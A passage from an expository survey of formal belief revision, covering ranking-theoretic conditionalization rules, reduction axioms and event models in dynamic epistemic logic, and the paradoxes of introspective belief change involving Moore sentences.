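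The numbers \*0 produces are also hard to interpret. How far it moves the locked-door worlds depends on the least plausible world where the door is unlocked. Suppose Alice's model had a fifth world, with rank 10, in which someone has stolen the lock. The same message would now move the locked-door worlds up by 11 ranks instead of 3, and w1 would end at rank 10 instead of rank 2. Alice would be five times as convinced that the door is unlocked, only because she had considered a far-fetched way it could be unlocked. If the ranks of φ-worlds had no upper limit, the formula would give no result. So \*0 writes lexicographic upgrade in numbers well, but the size of its shift doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

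### Evidence with a stated strength

Ranking theory makes strength part of the input. Spohn first presented the theory in the 1980s. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, explains why a sentence alone is not enough, using an agent called Sophia. She may learn that it is raining from a weather forecast, from a friend she trusts, or by seeing the rain herself. The proposition is the same each time, but its effect on her other beliefs may differ, so each piece of evidence comes with a number that reflects the reliability of its source. Huber gives rules for three formats of evidence, each modelled on a rule for updating probabilities:

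- Plain conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of the evidence. It gives the same ranks as \*2.
- Spohn conditionalization applies when the number n states how firmly the agent believes the evidence afterwards. The φ-worlds shift together until the best of them has rank 0, and the other worlds shift together until the best of them has rank n. Policy \*5 is the case n = 1.
- Shenoy conditionalization, named after Prakash Shenoy, applies when the number z states how much weight the new evidence adds. Every world where φ is false moves up by z, and then the ranks are normalised. Policy \*1 is the case z = 1.

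Policy \*0 also has Shenoy's form, with z equal to max(φ) + 1. Policies \*3 and \*4 fit none of the rules, because they change the distances between worlds where the evidence is false. Worlds w1 and w3 start two ranks apart, but \*3 leaves them one rank apart and \*4 leaves them tied.

On this view, Camargo's objection to \*5 depends on misreading its number. If n = 1 is how firmly the agent believes p after taking everything into account, then a belief that was firmer before should weaken. That result is perverse only if the number is the weight of the new evidence, as it is for Shenoy, whose rule never weakens a belief in response to evidence for it.

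Shenoy's rule also lets evidence accumulate. If Alice receives three mild messages that her door is unlocked, each with weight 1, her ranks change as follows:

| Messages received | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | Belief about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | locked |
| One | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Two | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | unlocked |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | unlocked, more firmly |

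The last three rows are the results of \*1, \*5 and \*0. In Alice's case, then, these policies are the same operation with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Because the weights add up, the order of factual messages makes no difference, and a message that the door is locked cancels an equally strong message that it is not. By contrast, repeating Spohn's rule with the same evidence and the same n changes nothing, so the agent has to combine the old and new evidence before choosing n.

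Weights can also handle both of the stories that needed opposite treatment. In the wildlife park, suppose seeing the creature's colour has weight 5, the local person's rule "if it is red, it is a bird" has weight 2, and the later close look at a non-bird has weight 10. The best world where the creature is red then has rank 0, and the best world where it is not red has rank 3, so the visitor still believes it is red and rejects the rule. In the murder case, suppose the assumption of a single culprit has weight 2, and the evidence against John and the evidence against Mary each have weight 5. Then "both did it" has rank 0, and each of them acting alone has rank 3. The stories' inventors favour these answers, and no purely order-based rule in the earlier comparison gave both. If the assumption had weight 6 instead, the investigator would conclude that exactly one of them was guilty without knowing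 which.

In Huber's example, Sophia revises her beliefs twice, and the numbers also determine what she gives up. At first she believes that Wednesday will be sunny (firmness 1), that it will rain on Tuesday (5), and that weather forecasts are always reliable (7). On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, which she accepts with firmness 13. She now believes that Wednesday will not be sunny, and still believes, with firmness 6, that forecasts are always reliable. But Tuesday turns out sunny, so she must give up either her belief that she heard the forecast correctly or her belief that forecasts are always reliable. She gives up her belief in the forecasts' reliability, which she held less firmly, and then believes again that Wednesday will be sunny.

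### Where the numbers come from

These answers depend on the weights, so the method is only as good as the reasons for choosing them. Spohn doesn't think intuition can supply those reasons, because our sense that belief comes in degrees is too vague to determine how the degrees should behave. He introduced ranks for a theoretical purpose, to represent how beliefs change, and according to Spohn (2009), we can work out how to measure ranks from those same changes.

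Huber proposes measuring an agent's degree of entrenchment for a sentence by the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it for the agent to stop disbelieving it. By this measure, Alice's rank of 1 for "the door is unlocked" means that one such source would be enough, as the table of messages shows. Huber acknowledges that these sources are idealisations and that real ones are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable. Two colleagues who repeat the same rumour should not count as two sources, but the arithmetic does not take their shared source into account.

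He justifies the rules with a theorem. An agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and will remain so after any evidence in these formats, if and only if its degrees of entrenchment form a ranking function and it updates them by the three rules. This is a good reason for an agent that already has numerical degrees to handle them this way, but a weaker reason for having them, since an agent with only a plausibility order also keeps its beliefs consistent and closed. Spohn shows in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples* that his rules entail all the standard AGM axioms for revision and contraction, but a plausibility order already satisfies these, so numbers bring no advantage there. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, as Camargo reports, think that a logic of belief change should begin without numbers and add them later. He replies that including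 them from the start gives a simpler account of degrees of conviction.

Numbers also leave one problem from Alice's story unsolved. Both Spohn's and Shenoy's rules keep the distances among φ-worlds and among the other worlds fixed, so a question that was independent of φ before the revision stays independent of it afterwards. Suppose Alice initially thinks that whether her door is locked is independent of whether her colleague will look at the right office. The colleague reports that the door is unlocked, and she shifts her ranks for the door. If she then learns that he looked at the wrong office, the rules leave her belief about the door unchanged, though it now has no support. Huber notes that Jonathan Weisberg has used this feature to argue that neither ranking theory nor its probabilistic counterpart can handle what he calls perceptual undermining. Alice could avoid the mistake by treating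 "my colleague said that the door is unlocked" as the evidence, but then her initial ranks must already cover the ways such a report could be wrong.

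## How can the revised beliefs be calculated from the old model?

We can find out what Alice believes after a message by writing out her new order and looking at its most plausible worlds, but we can also calculate the answer from the old order alone. Dynamic epistemic logic has an operator for each kind of revision. The formula [⇑φ]χ means that χ is true after a lexicographic upgrade with φ, [↑φ]χ means the same for a conservative upgrade, and [!φ]χ means the same for deletion. Reduction axioms turn any sentence with such an operator into an equivalent sentence without one, which we can check in the old model.

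The revised beliefs can be calculated from the old model because each operation follows a fixed rule, so the old model and the evidence together determine the new model and everything that is true in it. Van Benthem sums this up by saying that the epistemic present already contains the epistemic future. The language must also be able to express, in the old model, what will be true in the new one, and a language with only plain belief cannot do this.

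### Moving the operator inwards

Three of van Benthem's axioms for lexicographic upgrade deal with facts, negation and conjunction:

- [⇑φ]r ↔ r, for any basic sentence r. Changing the order changes no facts.
- [⇑φ]¬χ ↔ ¬[⇑φ]χ. The upgrade has exactly one outcome, so χ is false after it just when it is not the case that χ is true after it.
- [⇑φ](χ ∧ θ) ↔ ([⇑φ]χ ∧ [⇑φ]θ). A conjunction is true afterwards if both its parts are.

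The same three axioms hold for conservative upgrade. The versions for deletion add the condition that φ is true, because only truths can be announced. For example, one becomes [!φ]r ↔ (φ → r).

Each axiom moves the operator onto a shorter sentence, until it reaches a basic sentence and disappears. Belief needs an axiom of its own for each operation, because belief depends on the order and each operation changes the order differently. For deletion, the axiom is:

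[!φ]B^ψ χ ↔ (φ → B^(φ ∧ [!φ]ψ) [!φ]χ)

In words, if φ is true, then after learning it the agent believes χ given ψ exactly when it already believes that χ will be true after the announcement, given that φ is true and that ψ will be true after the announcement. The difference between being true now and being true after the announcement matters only for sentences about beliefs, because their truth value can change when the model changes. If ψ and χ are factual, then once φ is assumed true, the right-hand side reduces to B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ.

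The axiom for lexicographic upgrade uses Eφ, which means that φ is true in at least one world:

[⇑φ]B^ψ χ ↔ (E(φ ∧ [⇑φ]ψ) ∧ B^(φ ∧ [⇑φ]ψ) [⇑φ]χ) ∨ (¬E(φ ∧ [⇑φ]ψ) ∧ B^([⇑φ]ψ) [⇑φ]χ)

The formula covers two cases. If ψ will be true in some φ-world after the upgrade, the agent will believe χ given ψ just when it now believes that χ will be true, given that φ is true and ψ will be. If ψ will not be true in any φ-world, the agent will believe χ given ψ just when it now believes that χ will be true, given only that ψ will be.

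Conservative upgrade has the same two outcomes but a stricter test:

[↑φ]B^ψ χ ↔ (¬B^φ ¬[↑φ]ψ ∧ B^(φ ∧ [↑φ]ψ) [↑φ]χ) ∨ (B^φ ¬[↑φ]ψ ∧ B^([↑φ]ψ) [↑φ]χ)

Here the question is whether ψ will be true in any of the most plausible φ-worlds. (This version corrects a misplaced bracket in van Benthem's printed formula.) For factual sentences, the three axioms reduce to the following table.

| Operation | Test in the old model | Afterwards the agent believes χ given ψ if it already had |
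|---|---|---|
| Deletion | none (φ must be true) | B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ |
| Lexicographic upgrade | ψ is true in some φ-world | B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ |
| | ψ is true in no φ-world | B^ψ χ |
| Conservative upgrade | ψ is true in some most plausible φ-world | B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ |
| | ψ is true in no most plausible φ-world | B^ψ χ |

To see why the lexicographic axiom is sound, let S be the set of worlds where [⇑φ]ψ is true now. The upgrade neither adds nor removes worlds, so S is also the set of worlds where ψ will be true afterwards. After the upgrade, the agent believes χ given ψ if χ is then true in the most plausible members of S.

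Suppose S contains some φ-worlds. The upgrade puts every φ-world ahead of every non-φ-world, so the most plausible worlds in S are now all φ-worlds. It also keeps the old order among φ-worlds, so these are the same worlds that were the most plausible φ-worlds in S before the upgrade. The old conditional belief given φ ∧ [⇑φ]ψ depends on exactly these worlds.

If S contains no φ-worlds, its most plausible members are the same as before, because the upgrade keeps the old order among non-φ-worlds. The old conditional belief given [⇑φ]ψ therefore determines the revised belief.

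### Two calculations for Alice

Alice's old order is w1 (locked, lights off), then w2 (unlocked, lights off), then a tie between w3 (locked, lights on) and w4 (unlocked, lights on). She performs a lexicographic upgrade with ¬p, "the door is not locked".

She then believes q, that the lights are off, if [⇑¬p]Bq is true. Plain belief is conditional belief with a trivially true condition, and there are worlds where ¬p is true, so the axiom reduces this formula to B^(¬p) q. In the old order, the most plausible ¬p-world is w2, where the lights are off, so she believes q after the upgrade.

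The sentence [⇑¬p]B^p q means that, after the upgrade with ¬p, she believes q conditional on p, that is, supposing the door was locked after all. No world makes both ¬p and p true, so the axiom reduces the sentence to her old conditional belief, B^p q. The most plausible p-world in the old model is w1, where the lights are off, so she believes q given p as well. Both answers match the new order, w2, w4, w1, w3.

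The second calculation did not depend on Alice's order. A lexicographic upgrade with ¬p never changes a factual belief that is conditional on p, so if the message turns out to be wrong, Alice still has her old beliefs about what is true if the door is locked.

The axioms also let us prove the Success postulate for the operation ⇑φ when φ is factual, whereas AGM theory assumes it. If φ is true in some world, [⇑φ]Bφ reduces to B^φ φ, which is always true.

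### Why plain belief is not enough

Abe and Bob had the same plain beliefs until they learned that the party would not support the subsidy. Before then, the sentence "after an upgrade with ¬p, the agent believes q" was true of Abe and false of Bob, so no sentence about plain beliefs alone is equivalent to it. The missing information is in their conditional beliefs.

This problem does not arise in a plain Kripke model, where [!φ]Bχ reduces to φ → B[!φ]χ. Belief there is truth in all accessible worlds, so writing "if φ, then" inside the belief restricts it to the φ-worlds. This method fails when belief is truth in the most plausible worlds, because the most plausible φ-worlds may not be among the most plausible worlds overall.

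Conditional beliefs also change when the agent revises, so a language that includes them needs an axiom for those changes too. Van Benthem stresses that an axiom for plain beliefs alone would not handle repeated revision. Suppose that Alice hears that the door is unlocked (¬p) and then that the lights are on (¬q). She still believes that the door is unlocked if [⇑¬p][⇑¬q]B¬p is true. The calculation starts with the later message. Some worlds have the lights on, so [⇑¬q]B¬p reduces to B^(¬q) ¬p, and the whole sentence becomes [⇑¬p]B^(¬q) ¬p, which describes a conditional belief after the earlier message. Since the door is unlocked and the lights are on in w4, this reduces to B^(¬p ∧ ¬q) ¬p, which is trivially true, so Alice still believes that the door is unlocked.

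With conservative upgrades, the same steps lead to [↑¬p]B^(¬q) ¬p. The lights are off in w2, the most plausible unlocked-door world, so the axiom reduces this formula to B^(¬q) ¬p in the old order, which is false because w3 and w4 are tied. Alice therefore loses the belief she gained from the earlier message, just as the observer of the red bird lost the belief about its colour.

This result contradicts van Benthem's remark that, under conservative upgrade, receiving two compatible factual messages one after the other leaves the agent with the same plain beliefs as receiving their conjunction. A conservative upgrade with "the door is unlocked and the lights are on" would move w4 to the front, so Alice would believe that the door is unlocked. The remark is correct for lexicographic upgrade. For conservative upgrade, it holds if the later message is true in at least one of the most plausible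 worlds where the earlier one is true.

### Completeness and decidability

A logic is complete if its axioms and rules prove every valid sentence, meaning every sentence that is true at all worlds in all the models concerned. If the logic of conditional belief is complete, adding the reduction axioms gives a complete logic of revision. With these axioms, any valid sentence that contains revision operators can be proved equivalent to a sentence about conditional belief alone. That sentence must also be valid, so it has a proof in the logic of conditional belief, and the equivalence then gives a proof of the original. Van Benthem obtains complete logics for deletion, lexicographic upgrade and conservative upgrade in this way.

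The same translation shows that these logics are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given sentence is valid. The procedure translates the sentence and then applies the decision procedure for conditional belief.

Translation can make a sentence exponentially longer, so a decidable logic might still be impractical. Carsten Lutz showed in 2006 that one can avoid this growth when adding public announcements to the standard logic of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding whether a single-agent sentence with announcements can be true is NP-complete, like the same problem for ordinary propositional logic. However, the logic becomes undecidable if the language can also describe the unlimited repetition of announcements. Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss proved that no system of axioms captures all the valid sentences of this extended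 language.

### One rule for many kinds of event

Each new way of reordering worlds seems to need a new axiom. Van Benthem and Fenrong Liu found a method for deriving these axioms automatically from the definition of the new order, if the definition is in a suitable notation. Baltag and Smets (2016), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, which first appeared in 2008, avoid new axioms by using a single update rule.

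Their event models have three parts: a finite set of events that may be taking place, a precondition for each event, and a plausibility order on the events. The precondition is a sentence that must be true for the event to occur. The order records which event the agent thinks it is witnessing, just as the order on worlds records what the agent thinks the world is like. Combining a plausibility model with an event model produces a new plausibility model as follows:

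1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of e is true in w.
2. The facts in (w, e) are the same as the facts in w.
3. (w, e) ≤ (v, f) if and only if e < f, or e and f are equally plausible and w ≤ v.

The third clause, the priority rule, ranks the updated worlds by the order on events and uses the old order on worlds only to break ties. Baltag and Smets present this as the natural dynamic generalisation of AGM revision, because it gives incoming information priority over prior beliefs.

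Lexicographic upgrade with φ needs two events. Event e has the precondition φ, event f has the precondition ¬φ, and e is strictly more plausible than f. Each world meets exactly one of the preconditions, so each world appears in exactly one pair. Now compare two worlds w and v:

- If φ is true in w and false in v, the pairs are (w, e) and (v, f). Since e < f, w comes strictly before v, whatever their old order was.
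- If φ has the same truth value in both, they share the same event, and the old order decides.

These two clauses define lexicographic upgrade. In Alice's case the evidence is ¬p, and the new order is (w2, e), (w4, e), (w1, f), (w3, f). Belardinelli and Zhang use the same kind of model for their two-world version of her story.

Other descriptions of the event give other revisions. A single event with the precondition φ gives deletion, because worlds where φ is false have no event to pair with. Conservative upgrade requires a precondition that is true in exactly the most plausible φ-worlds. The Encyclopedia entry therefore adds an operator ∗ to the language, where ∗φ is true in a world if φ is true there and false in every strictly more plausible world. Two events with the preconditions ∗φ and ¬∗φ then give conservative upgrade if the first event is more plausible than the second.

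Event models can also represent uncertainty about the message itself. Suppose that Alice glimpses a notification on her phone. She thinks it is probably an advertisement, which could arrive in any of her four worlds, but it might be a report that the door is unlocked. The new model pairs all four worlds with the advertisement. It also pairs w2 and w4, where the door is unlocked, with the report, which makes six worlds in total. The most plausible is w1 with the advertisement, so she still believes that the door is locked.

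Baltag and Smets write that their priority rule can simulate many revision policies. Restrained revision is an exception when the event model is finite. Below the top of the order, restrained revision uses the evidence only to break ties. To break a tie under the priority rule, the φ-world needs a strictly more plausible event than the ¬φ-world. Ties at ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on each need a further step down in the order on events, since otherwise the φ-world from a lower tie would overtake the ¬φ-world from a higher one. A finite event model has only finitely many steps, so no single one performs restrained revision on every plausibility model.

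The priority rule also has trouble with signals that ought to balance. Van Benthem considers an agent who believes p and then observes an equally strong signal against it. If the event order is strict, the signal overrides the belief. He notes that Guillaume Aucher handles such cases by giving worlds numerical ranks. Events can be ranked too. In the two-event model above, giving e rank 0 and f rank z, adding each event's rank to that of its world, and normalising yields Shenoy's rule with weight z. Under this rule, a message can weaken a belief without reversing it.

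### Axioms and composition for event models

The reduction axiom for event models is simplest for safe belief. The agent safely believes χ at a world, written □χ, if χ is true in every world at least as plausible as that one. True evidence cannot overturn a safe belief in a fact, because it never rules out the actual world. Conditional belief can be defined from safe belief and E: B^ψ χ holds if there are no ψ-worlds, or if □(ψ → χ) is true at some ψ-world.

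Under the axiom, the agent will safely believe χ after an event e that can occur if two conditions hold now. First, for every event strictly more plausible than e, χ would be true after that event in every world where it could occur. Second, for every event as plausible as e, including e itself, the agent safely believes that χ will be true after it. These conditions match the priority rule, under which a strictly more plausible event brings in worlds from anywhere in the old order, while an equally plausible event brings in only worlds that were already at least as plausible as the actual one. Baltag and Smets completely axiomatise the logic with this axiom and the usual ones for facts, negation and conjunction.

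Two successive events also have the same effect as a single, more complicated event. For hard evidence, announcing φ and then ψ is equivalent to announcing that φ is true and that ψ will be true after φ is announced. Two event models likewise combine into one whose events are pairs, with one event from each model. In the combined order, the later event has to take priority. The Encyclopedia entry's definition gives priority to the earlier event, which appears to be a mistake. Under that definition, if Alice heard that her door was unlocked and then, from an equally trusted source, that it was locked, she would still believe the first message.

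### From a postulate back to a reordering

So far the calculation has started from a rule for reordering worlds and derived its axioms. Van Benthem also works in the opposite direction, from axioms to rule, using a technique called frame correspondence. A sentence may hold in a model only because of which basic sentences are true at which worlds. If it holds however one assigns truth values to the basic sentences, it expresses a condition on the arrows or the order itself. Positive introspection, for example, holds under every assignment exactly when the accessibility relation is transitive.

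Let ♠ be an unspecified operation that takes a plausibility order and a non-empty set of φ-worlds and returns a total order on the same worlds. We can then ask what each postulate requires of ♠ if it must hold whichever sets of worlds φ, ψ and χ pick out.

- Success, [♠φ]Bφ, requires only that the most plausible worlds afterwards are φ-worlds.
- [♠φ]Bχ ↔ B^φ χ requires them to be exactly the old most plausible φ-worlds. Lexicographic, conservative and restrained revision all comply.
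- The lexicographic axiom, in the factual form given in the table, requires ♠ to be lexicographic upgrade.

The proof of the last claim tests the worlds two at a time. Take any two worlds x and y, let ψ be true in just these two, and let χ be true only in x. The agent then believes χ given ψ exactly when x is strictly more plausible than y. So the axiom determines when x comes strictly before y in the new order:

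- If φ is true in both or in neither, x comes first exactly when it did before.
- If φ is true only in x, x comes first.
- If φ is true only in y, x does not come first.

Running the test again with x and y swapped shows whether y comes first or the two are tied. Doing this for every pair of worlds determines the whole order, which is the result of lexicographic upgrade. The same test applied to the conservative axiom gives conservative upgrade.

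Postulates about plain belief cannot single out one revision policy, because they constrain only the most plausible worlds in the new order. Van Benthem (2012), in *Two Logical Faces of Belief Revision*, concludes that the axioms of Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic must govern conditional beliefs or safe beliefs to pin down one policy. Safe belief gives the shorter proof, because what an agent safely believes at a world depends directly on which worlds are at least as plausible as that one. He doubts that characterising policies one by one is the most illuminating project when a single priority rule covers so many of them. For event models without a plausibility order, he shows that the reduction axioms determine the update rule up to a structure-preserving map between models, but he does not carry out the corresponding analysis for the priority rule.

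## What happens when the evidence is about the agent's own beliefs?

Alice's messages have all been about her door or her lights. The upgrade operators also accept sentences about beliefs, so the evidence can be Bp, "Alice believes that the door is locked". Taken literally, this evidence favours worlds where she already believes p over worlds where she doesn't. Coming to believe p is a different change, made through ordinary revision by p or by directly changing her accessibility relation.

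### Why an introspective agent learns nothing

If a single agent has one plausibility order that covers all the worlds, Bφ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. This condition doesn't depend on w, so Bφ is true either everywhere or nowhere.

If Bφ is true everywhere, none of the four operations changes the order:

- Deletion removes the worlds where Bφ is false, and there are none.
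- Lexicographic upgrade puts Bφ-worlds ahead of the others. There are no others, so the old order decides every comparison.
- Conservative upgrade moves the most plausible Bφ-worlds to the front. These are the most plausible worlds overall, so they are already there.
- Restrained revision does the same, and tied worlds stay tied because Bφ is true in both.

If Bφ is false everywhere, nobody can truthfully announce it, and the three reorderings don't change the order because no world fits the evidence. Numerical ranks don't change either, because Shenoy's rule moves up either every world or none, and normalising restores the old ranks. So evidence of the form Bφ never changes the model. The same argument covers ¬Bφ and conditional beliefs, which also have the same truth value at every world. If Alice believes that the door is locked, she learns nothing from being told that she believes it,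 and she ignores anyone who tells her that she doesn't.

More general models give the same result. In the models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the worlds may fall into several separate groups, each with its own order, and the agent has already ruled out every group except the one that contains the actual world. Bφ has the same truth value throughout each group, so the evidence can only remove or demote worlds that the agent had already excluded. In a KD45 model without an order, any world accessible from w has the same accessible worlds as w, so Bφ has the same truth value at both. A true announcement of Bφ therefore deletes no accessible world.

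In real life, such a message might still teach Alice something, for instance that her colleague has been watching her, but the operations don't represent this. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that standard revision treats an observation of φ as informing the agent only that φ should be believed. In their counterexample, a trekker in Nepal observes that it is raining in Boston and might conclude that Nepal has cable television.

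### An agent that can learn about itself

The proof depends on introspection, but people sometimes find out what they believe. Suppose Dora drives to work every day by a long route that avoids an old bridge. Let p be "the bridge is unsafe" and q be "Dora once read the inspection report". Her model has three worlds and no plausibility order, and x is the actual world.

| World | Bridge unsafe (p) | Read the report (q) | Worlds she leaves open there | Does she believe p there? |
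|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | yes | x, y | yes |
| y | yes | no | y, z | no |
| z | no | no | y, z | no |

At x, Dora believes that the bridge is unsafe, because it is unsafe in both x and y. She has no view about the report. She doesn't believe that she believes the bridge is unsafe, because she considers y possible, and at y she has no opinion about whether the bridge is safe. Positive introspection fails because the relation isn't transitive. Arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, but not from x to z.

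Now a friend persuades Dora that nobody would make that detour for the scenery, and she accepts as hard evidence that she believes the bridge is unsafe. Deletion removes y and z, where Bp is false. Only x is left, with an arrow to itself, so Dora now believes q, that she once read the report. The evidence wasn't about the report, but among the worlds she had left open, she held the belief only in one where she had read it, so she has reasoned from a belief to its cause. She is also introspective now, since a single world with an arrow to itself satisfies all the KD45 axioms.

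Soft evidence works the same way if each world has its own plausibility order. If x and y are tied as the most plausible worlds in Dora's order at x, any of the three reorderings makes x more plausible than y. She then believes q but can still give up that belief.

Dora is unsure what she believes but not wrong about it, whereas Belardinelli and Zhang's employer, who favours one gender while denying it, is wrong about their own beliefs. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives a two-world model that fits this case, though it serves a different purpose there. Let p be "candidates of one gender are better qualified". It is false in the actual world w and true in v, and the only arrow from each world leads to the other. At w the employer believes p. At v they would not believe p, so at w they also believe that they don't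 believe it.

Suppose the hiring record now proves to the employer that they do believe p. Deletion removes v, the only world they considered possible, so they end up believing everything, as Alice did. A plausibility order prevents this. If, at each world, the employer ranks the world the arrow leads to first and the other second, evidence for Bp moves w to the front of both orders. Since p is false in w, the employer now believes ¬p and has lost the prejudice by learning of it. This result depends on w being the only world in the model where the employer believes p. If there were a third world where p is true and the employer believes it, ranked just behind v, the same evidence could leave the prejudice in place.

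*Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) models agents who may falsely believe that they are paying attention. An agent who misses an announcement believes that nothing happened. An agent who hears it learns its content and also learns that they were attentive. The model represents the second of these by letting arrows run from an attentive event only to other attentive events.

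Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *DDL Unlimited*, think introspection is too strong even for ideal agents. Suppose an agent believes φ and believes that it does, and then gives up only the belief about itself. Positive introspection would force it to give up φ too, which seems wrong to them. Likewise, an agent that stops believing that it lacks a belief in φ shouldn't start believing φ as a result. They are more inclined to keep the weaker requirement, met by Dora but not by the employer, that an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are never false.

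### "It is raining, and you don't believe it"

Evidence can also combine a fact with a claim about the agent's beliefs. The best-known example is the Moore sentence, "p, and I do not believe p", named after G. E. Moore. It can be true, but it is absurd to assert.

Suppose Alice has no idea whether it is raining (p). Her model has two equally plausible worlds, one rainy and one dry. A friend truthfully tells her, "It is raining, and you don't believe it." The evidence is p ∧ ¬Bp.

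1. Alice doesn't believe p, and this is true in both worlds. So p ∧ ¬Bp is true in the rainy world and false in the dry one.
2. Each of the four operations makes the rainy world the only most plausible one.
3. Bp is now true in every remaining world, so p ∧ ¬Bp is false in every remaining world.

Alice correctly believes that it is raining and that her friend's statement is no longer true. Yet the Success postulate requires her to believe that statement after revising by it, and she believes its negation.

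The reduction axiom for lexicographic upgrade makes [⇑φ]Bφ equivalent to B^φ [⇑φ]φ when φ is true in some world. In that case, the agent believes φ after the upgrade only if she already believes, given φ, that φ will still be true afterward. This condition always holds for factual sentences, but it can fail for sentences about the agent's own beliefs, because the upgrade can change those beliefs.

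The old conditional belief B^φ φ, by contrast, is always true. Researchers therefore distinguish static revision, which changes beliefs about the situation before the message, from dynamic revision, which produces beliefs about the situation after it, including the new beliefs themselves. Conditional belief expresses static revision, and an upgrade performs dynamic revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares static revision to studying an old photograph of oneself. Alice can learn that she was in a rainy town when the photograph was taken and didn't believe it was raining, but nothing she learns changes the photograph.

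Success holds for static revision but not for dynamic revision. *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* describes the assumption that dynamic revision obeys Success as an old conceptual error that had affected every attempt at a full logic of introspective belief change. On its account, dynamic revision should obey Success only for sentences that are not about beliefs. Baltag and Sadrzadeh likewise argue that some AGM postulates need changing once the evidence can include sentences such as Moore's.

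The encyclopedia takes its photograph analogy further than it needs to by adding that, after a static revision by the Moore sentence, the agent still doesn't believe that p is true now. This suits its example of a share price, which may have changed since the agent looked, but not the rain outside Alice's window. In the logics discussed here, facts never change, so anything factual that Alice concludes about the moment before the call also holds after it.

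### The paradoxes of introspective belief change

The distinction took some time to become clear, and logicians tested it mainly in Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic. In the basic form of this logic, an agent has beliefs only about the outside world. The formula [∗φ]Bψ means that the agent believes ψ after revising by φ, and neither φ nor ψ may contain B. Full dynamic doxastic logic allows B in both.

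Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997), in *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic*, classify agents by whether they can revise their beliefs and whether they have beliefs about their own beliefs. AGM theory mostly describes agents that can revise their beliefs but have none about themselves, such as a database that accepts new entries. An introspective agent that can revise may accept only factual evidence, or it may also accept evidence about its own beliefs. Even factual evidence causes problems for such an agent.

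Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, illustrate this with a coin. An agent tosses it and doesn't look. Let h be "the coin landed heads". The agent doesn't believe ¬h, and correctly believes that they don't believe h. Then the agent looks and sees heads. The argument uses Success and half of the Vacuity postulate. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this half Preservation, and it requires the agent to keep all their beliefs if the evidence doesn't contradict them.

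1. By Success, they now believe h.
2. Nothing they believed ruled out h, so by Preservation they keep every old belief, including the belief that they don't believe h.
3. They now believe that the coin landed heads and that they don't believe it did.

With positive introspection, looking at the coin has a worse result. The agent also believes that they believe h, so their beliefs contradict each other and they believe everything.

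The problem lies with the Preservation postulate, which keeps old beliefs when the evidence is consistent with them. "The coin landed heads" and "I don't believe that it landed heads" can both be true, so the evidence is consistent with the old belief. But once the agent accepts the evidence, the old belief is false. AGM avoids this problem because its belief sets contain no sentences about the agent's beliefs.

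*Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, by Lindström and Rabinowicz, contains a further paradox that doesn't use Preservation. It starts from four plausible principles. The agent believes its evidence after revising by it (Success). Every revision has some outcome. A consistent agent stays consistent when it learns something true. A consistent agent is never wrong when it believes that it lacks a belief. Now suppose that φ is true and a consistent agent doesn't believe it. The Moore sentence "φ, and I do not believe φ" is then true, so the agent could learn it and stay consistent. But by Success it would then believe φ and also believe that it doesn't believe φ, which the last principle rules out for a consistent agent. So a consistent agent must already believe every truth.

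The companion argument in Lindström and Rabinowicz uses the sentence "I believe φ, and φ is false". In it, a few modest-looking principles, including that the agent is never wrong when it believes that it has a belief, together imply that all the agent's beliefs are true.

### Four answers

Lindström and Rabinowicz first tried a more careful revision. Before accepting φ, the agent gives up any belief that φ is false, and then the belief that it doesn't believe φ. This deals with the coin example. However, the agent may also believe that it believes that it doesn't believe h, and so on at higher levels. The revision removes these further beliefs only if the agent is never wrong about its own beliefs, which is the assumption that causes the problem with Moore sentences. Lindström and Rabinowicz judged the proposal ad hoc and looked for another.

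Their preferred answer gives each sentence a truth value at a pair of worlds: the one in which the agent holds its beliefs and the one those beliefs are about. The conclusion of the coin argument is still valid, but it now means that, after looking, the agent believes that the coin landed heads and that it did not believe this before. An extra operator, †, shifts what the beliefs are about to the new situation. With † in front, the conclusion would mean that the agent has a false belief about its present state, but that version is not valid. Likewise, the agent can learn that the Moore sentence was true a moment ago.

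Bonanno reaches the same result by numbering the belief operators, with B₀ for belief before the evidence and B₁ for belief after it. Preservation then carries the belief ¬B₀h forward, so after looking, the agent believes h and believes that it didn't believe h at time 0. Preservation implies nothing about ¬B₁h. Friedman and Halpern make a parallel point about factual change. In their view, revision requires only sentences whose truth doesn't change, not an unchanging world, as is often said. "At time 0 the block is on the table" is such a sentence, because moving the block later doesn't make it false.

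In van Benthem's logic, two kinds of formula describe the two situations. Before looking, the agent believes, conditional on heads, that it doesn't believe heads, but after the upgrade it believes that it does. Preservation holds for factual beliefs but fails for the belief ¬Bh. The logic therefore lacks a convenient feature of most logics, that a law about basic sentences remains a law when complex sentences replace them.

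Segerberg's own answer, in *Moore problems in full dynamic doxastic logic* (2006), is to redefine revision by φ as the old operation applied to φ ∧ Bφ. The coin-tosser already believes that they don't believe h (¬Bh), which h ∧ Bh contradicts, so Preservation no longer applies and they can drop that belief. Similar problems arise one level up, with beliefs such as "I believe φ, but I don't believe that I believe it". Segerberg shows that an ordinary logic of belief with consistency and positive introspection rules out the initial beliefs that lead to these problems. Revising by a Moore sentence still gives the agent inconsistent beliefs, but Segerberg accepts this and treats such sentences as blindspots, a term from Roy Sorensen.

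| Answer | What changes | After the agent sees heads |
|---|---|---|
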